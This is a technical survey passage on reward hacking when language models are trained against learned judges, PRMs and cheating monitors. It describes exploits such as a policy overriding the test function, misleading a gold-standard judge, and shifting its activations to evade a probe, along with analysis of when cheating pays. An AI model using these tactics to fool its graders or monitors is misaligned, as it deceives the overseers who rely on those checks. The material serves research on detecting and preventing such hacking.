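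Each judge has a false-positive rate of 10 percent in both columns, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. The difference matters once training shifts the policy towards bad outputs that the training judge accepts. The second judge then accepts 10 percent of those outputs if the two judges' errors are unrelated and 80 percent if they are mostly shared. With shared errors, both judges' scores rise, as they would if the policy were improving.

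A developer can estimate the overlap before training by showing both judges the same bad outputs. But the estimate covers only the kinds of output the developer thought to include, and the policy may find a kind on which the judges agree much more often.

Judges from different companies can share errors too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. They penalized every response that a judge, Qwen3-235B, flagged as reward hacking. In the first three runs, this judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent during training. Three judges not used in the reward also became less accurate on the same responses: DeepSeek V4 Flash by 34 percent, Kimi K2.5 by 33 percent and GLM 5.1 by 30 percent.

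With only three runs, these figures are imprecise (the 95 percent interval for GLM 5.1 runs from 12 to 48), but none of the intervals includes zero. The judges all used the same prompt, which may explain some of the overlap. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or improved prompts might do better.

A second verifier is more likely to have different flaws if it works differently from the first, such as a string match, a set of unit tests or a person who reads the responses. Two learned verifiers can also complement each other. The two PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues trained against failed in opposite ways: one rewarded elaborate but wrong mathematics, and the other rewarded a single empty sentence. Each might have exposed the exploit that worked on the other.

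### Reasoning judges and a gold-standard judge

A judge that reasons before giving a score usually does better in accuracy tests, so developers might expect it to be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no single right answer. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that scored whole responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which most had learned to do by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

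Each small judge then supplied the reward for policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold-standard judge, which did not contribute to the reward, scored the policies on 1,000 separate requests.

The non-reasoning judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and all led to reward hacking. The training score climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

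For policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, scores from the gold-standard judge also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very steeply. The researchers read about 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it had learned a systematic way to mislead the gold-standard judge instead of carrying out the requests, even though rising scores from a held-out verifier are usually taken as a sign of success. Rewriting that judge's instructions to target the behaviour did not help.

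The same behaviour misled a second OpenAI judge, GPT-4.1, which scores Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing each response with a baseline model's. This policy, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6 percent on the benchmark's creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent, and 39.1 percent on its harder general requests. A later policy, which started from the same model and was trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder requests. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

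The small judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict these outcomes. In the table, 100 would be perfect agreement.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement | Trained policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as the reward rose |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Fell as the reward rose |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low as the reward rose |
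| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold-standard judge almost equally often, but only the one trained to imitate its reasoning produced policies that the gold-standard judge scored highly. Imitation plausibly also passed on the gold-standard judge's flaws, so the same responses fooled both judges. The gold-standard judge was a poor held-out verifier for these runs because it had been used to train the judges that provided the reward, even though it never provided the reward itself. Inherited flaws can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training any of the judges. But GPT-4.1 may share some flaws with gpt-oss-120b, since OpenAI developed both.

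### PRM ensembles and retraining

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a policy with 3 billion parameters to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A process reward model (PRM), trained on 10,000 games played by an earlier version of the policy, scored each action by estimating how likely it was to lead to success. After 400 steps of training against the PRM, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82 to 70 percent, while the score the PRM gave it on validation tasks kept rising.

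Measuring success directly takes a lot of resources for many agents, so Choudhury looked for a warning sign that takes fewer. One idea was to train several PRMs on different parts of the data and check whether their scores diverged. The scores did not diverge, and all of them rose throughout training. The PRMs were all trained on games played by the same policy, so they probably gave wrong scores to the same unfamiliar actions.

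This experiment tested the ensemble only as a detector. Using it as a reward would run into the same difficulty. Suppose a response must pass three judges, and each accepts a certain exploit 60 percent of the time. All three accept it only 22 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 60 percent of the time if they make the same errors. Requiring all three to agree also rejects more good responses. If each judge independently accepts 90 percent of good responses, only 73 percent pass all three.

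Retraining the PRM worked better than adding copies of it. In each round, Choudhury collected new games from the current policy, trained a new PRM on them, and trained the policy against that PRM. The success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 percent over three rounds. Each new PRM is trained on the results of actions that the policy has come to favor. The method requires a reliable way to tell whether the policy completed the task in each game.

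### Judges trained alongside the policy

The judge can also change during a run. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated its judge at every training step. This judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that compared a whole math solution with the reference answer, so it didn't score individual steps.

For each update, a program picks one of the policy's solutions that has the right answer. A language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the program checks the result. The reward model then trains on the pair with the loss

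$$-\log\sigma\big(R_{\text{right}}-R_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the right solution scores well above the wrong one. Since the wrong solution is a rewritten version of the right one, the two probably have much the same style, which would make it hard for the reward model to separate them by style alone.

The program is suited to picking correct solutions because it rarely accepts a wrong one. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct. But it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it couldn't extract an answer written in an unusual form. The reward model can score such solutions, so the method uses the program only to supply training examples.

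Hong and colleagues compared this method with rewards from the program alone and from a frozen copy of the reward model. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Program only | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The paper reports an average of 38.9 for the Qwen run with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2. In that run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 as accuracy began to collapse. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

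The updates barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard test, which was 89.4 percent at the start and stayed around 89.7 percent during training. The developer could not have used that test to determine which version was safe to train against.

The updated reward model beat the program by only half a point on each policy. The method requires such a program, so a developer who can use the method could use the program as the reward instead. Co-training would be more valuable where a program can confirm some right answers but misses many others.

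*RL Tango* (2025) applies co-training to step scores. Its verifier, which has 7 billion parameters, writes a verdict on each step of a solution and then on the whole. Both the policy and the verifier train by reinforcement learning. The verifier's main reward is 1 if its final verdict matches a check against the known answer. The policy receives a reward for a right answer and a small positive or negative reward for each step, divided by the number of steps. The verifier gets one update after every three updates to the policy.

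The method calculates separate advantages for the outcome and the steps and then combines them:

$$A=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. It multiplies the step advantages after they are computed, so lowering it weakens the effect of the step rewards even when all the answers in a group are wrong and $A_{\text{outcome}}$ is zero. In such a group, a weight on a sub-reward inside a summed reward would cancel out.

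In *RL Tango*, the policy averaged 46.1 percent on five math benchmarks after 200 steps, compared with 37.0 percent for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. On a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, a policy trained with a frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below one trained without a verifier. These experiments measured accuracy but not hacking, so they don't show whether the frozen verifier's scores were exploited or merely wrong.

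A verifier can also learn to hack its own reward during training. Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier collapsed into marking every solution incorrect, which was rewarded most of the time. The researchers prevented this by giving more weight to verdicts on correct solutions. They also argue that the randomness in a written verdict makes the reward harder to hack. But randomness alone offers little protection, because an exploit the verifier accepts 80 percent of the time still gets a high average reward.

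In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model writes mathematical proofs and a verifier looks for faults in them. A further step, called meta-verification, checks the faults the verifier reports and, according to the paper, substantially reduces the number it invents. Training alternates between the verifier and the proof writer, so a better verifier helps train a better proof writer, whose harder proofs become new training data for the verifier. Meta-verification can catch invented faults but not faults the verifier missed, which are the ones that let a bad proof earn a high reward.

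### Penalizing or excluding flagged responses

A monitor is a verifier that looks for cheating instead of grading quality. When it flags a response, the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward or exclude the response from the update (called screening). Most of the evidence on this choice comes from coding tasks. The policies wrote no separate reasoning, so the monitors read finished responses, not intermediate steps.

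In the coding task that Wong and colleagues used, a response earns a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The prompt names the testing function. If the policy defines its own function with that name, the new function replaces the real tests and can make any program pass. Without a monitor, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit this in all ten runs.

A preliminary benchmark from December 2025 used the same loophole with three runs per setting. Without a monitor, the trained policy cheated in 79 percent of its responses to test problems. With a monitor that was always right, a penalty reduced this rate to about zero, and exclusion reduced it to 0.9 percent. Both methods also produced policies that solved more problems than a policy trained without the loophole.

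With imperfect monitors, the penalty prevented more hacking than exclusion but reduced performance more. Across all monitors, the cheating rate exceeded 20 percent in four runs with exclusion and in one with a penalty. At equal monitor accuracy, the solve rate was about 2.3 percentage points higher for policies trained with exclusion (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm lowers the reward of an honest response under a penalty, while under exclusion the response has no effect.

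Greater monitor accuracy correlated with better coding performance under both methods, but it had no clear relationship with the cheating rate. One judge was right only about half the time during training, but its penalty offered some protection because it flagged 85 to 95 percent of the cheating responses. The judge also raised many false alarms, and the penalty clearly reduced coding ability.

Exclusion looked less safe in the larger study of November 2026, which used ten runs per setting and trained for twice as long. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacked if cheating responses came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct responses nearly disappeared. Even with a monitor that was always right, four of the ten runs that excluded flagged responses were hacked. The monitor flagged a response only if it replaced the tests and its program was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but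 contained a correct program stayed in the update and earned the full reward, so the policy still learned to replace the tests, and exclusion did not penalize it for doing so.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a monitor is right about any response with probability $p$, every response compiles, and the policy solves a given problem honestly with probability $s$. With a penalty $P$, a cheating response earns $3.5-pP$ on average, while an honest attempt earns $0.5+3s-(1-p)P$. Honesty pays better only if

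$$(2p-1)\,P>3(1-s).$$

In the main experiments, the penalty equalled the reward of 3 for a correct solution. With a 90 percent accurate monitor, cheating has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than 20 percent of the time. With 70 percent accuracy, this threshold rises to 60 percent. The policy's average success rate on the training problems started at only 20 percent. With a 90 percent accurate monitor, a penalty of 4 would give honest attempts the higher expected reward even on problems that the policy never solves, but each false alarm would subtract more reward.

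Even without a monitor, the policy learned to cheat in fewer runs when the problems were easier. When its average success rate started at 49 percent instead of 20 percent, it learned to cheat in 60 percent of unmonitored runs instead of all of them. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not just delay the cheating.

The formula assumes that the monitor errs at random. Wong and colleagues simulated such monitors by reversing correct labels at random, and even the one with 70 percent accuracy did at least as well as their real judge and their probe, a small classifier that read the policy's internal activations. The judge, Qwen3-235B, was right on 86 percent of responses in a test before training, but the policy could learn which cheating responses the judge missed. With a penalty from either real monitor, the policy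 still hacked in most runs. It ended up only slightly better at coding than before training with the judge's penalty, and slightly worse with the probe's.

The judges' accuracy before training also did not show which one would be best to train with. GLM 5.1 scored 85 percent in the same test, about the same as Qwen3-235B. Policies trained with a penalty from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of problems, and those trained with a penalty from Qwen3-235B solved 12.7 percent.

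### Pressure on the monitor

A larger penalty makes cheating less rewarding, but it also increases the reward for evading the monitor. Wong and colleagues found that half the original penalty didn't reduce hacking at all. When they doubled the original penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed. In those runs, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote useless code that the probe did not flag.

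With the probe, the policy first cheated in ways the probe had always missed. Later in training, the policy's activations shifted so that the probe gave cheating responses lower scores. Exclusion prevented this shift, but the policy could still cheat in ways the probe missed. With the judge, exclusion did not help.

A monitor can become less reliable even when the policy never cheats. In one run, a very sensitive probe produced so many false alarms that the policy also had to learn to avoid them. No hacking appeared, but by the end the probe detected only 48 percent of a set of known cheating responses, down from 89 percent. A developer who kept using that probe to evaluate the policy could easily have missed hacking that began later.

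On two tasks outside coding, the researchers then made the monitors more sensitive, added easier problems, and combined the probe with exclusion. In one task, the policy answers patients' questions and can earn half the reward by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests. These improved settings reduced such answers by 23.2 percentage points with a judge, without lowering accuracy, and by 22.4 points with a probe, which lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Both rates ended close to that of a policy trained without the loophole.

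In the other task, the policy writes short biographies and can raise its reward by inventing details. A stronger and more sensitive judge reduced this behaviour by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had detected 68 percent of invented details in its own test data, but it detected only about 30 percent of those that appeared during training.
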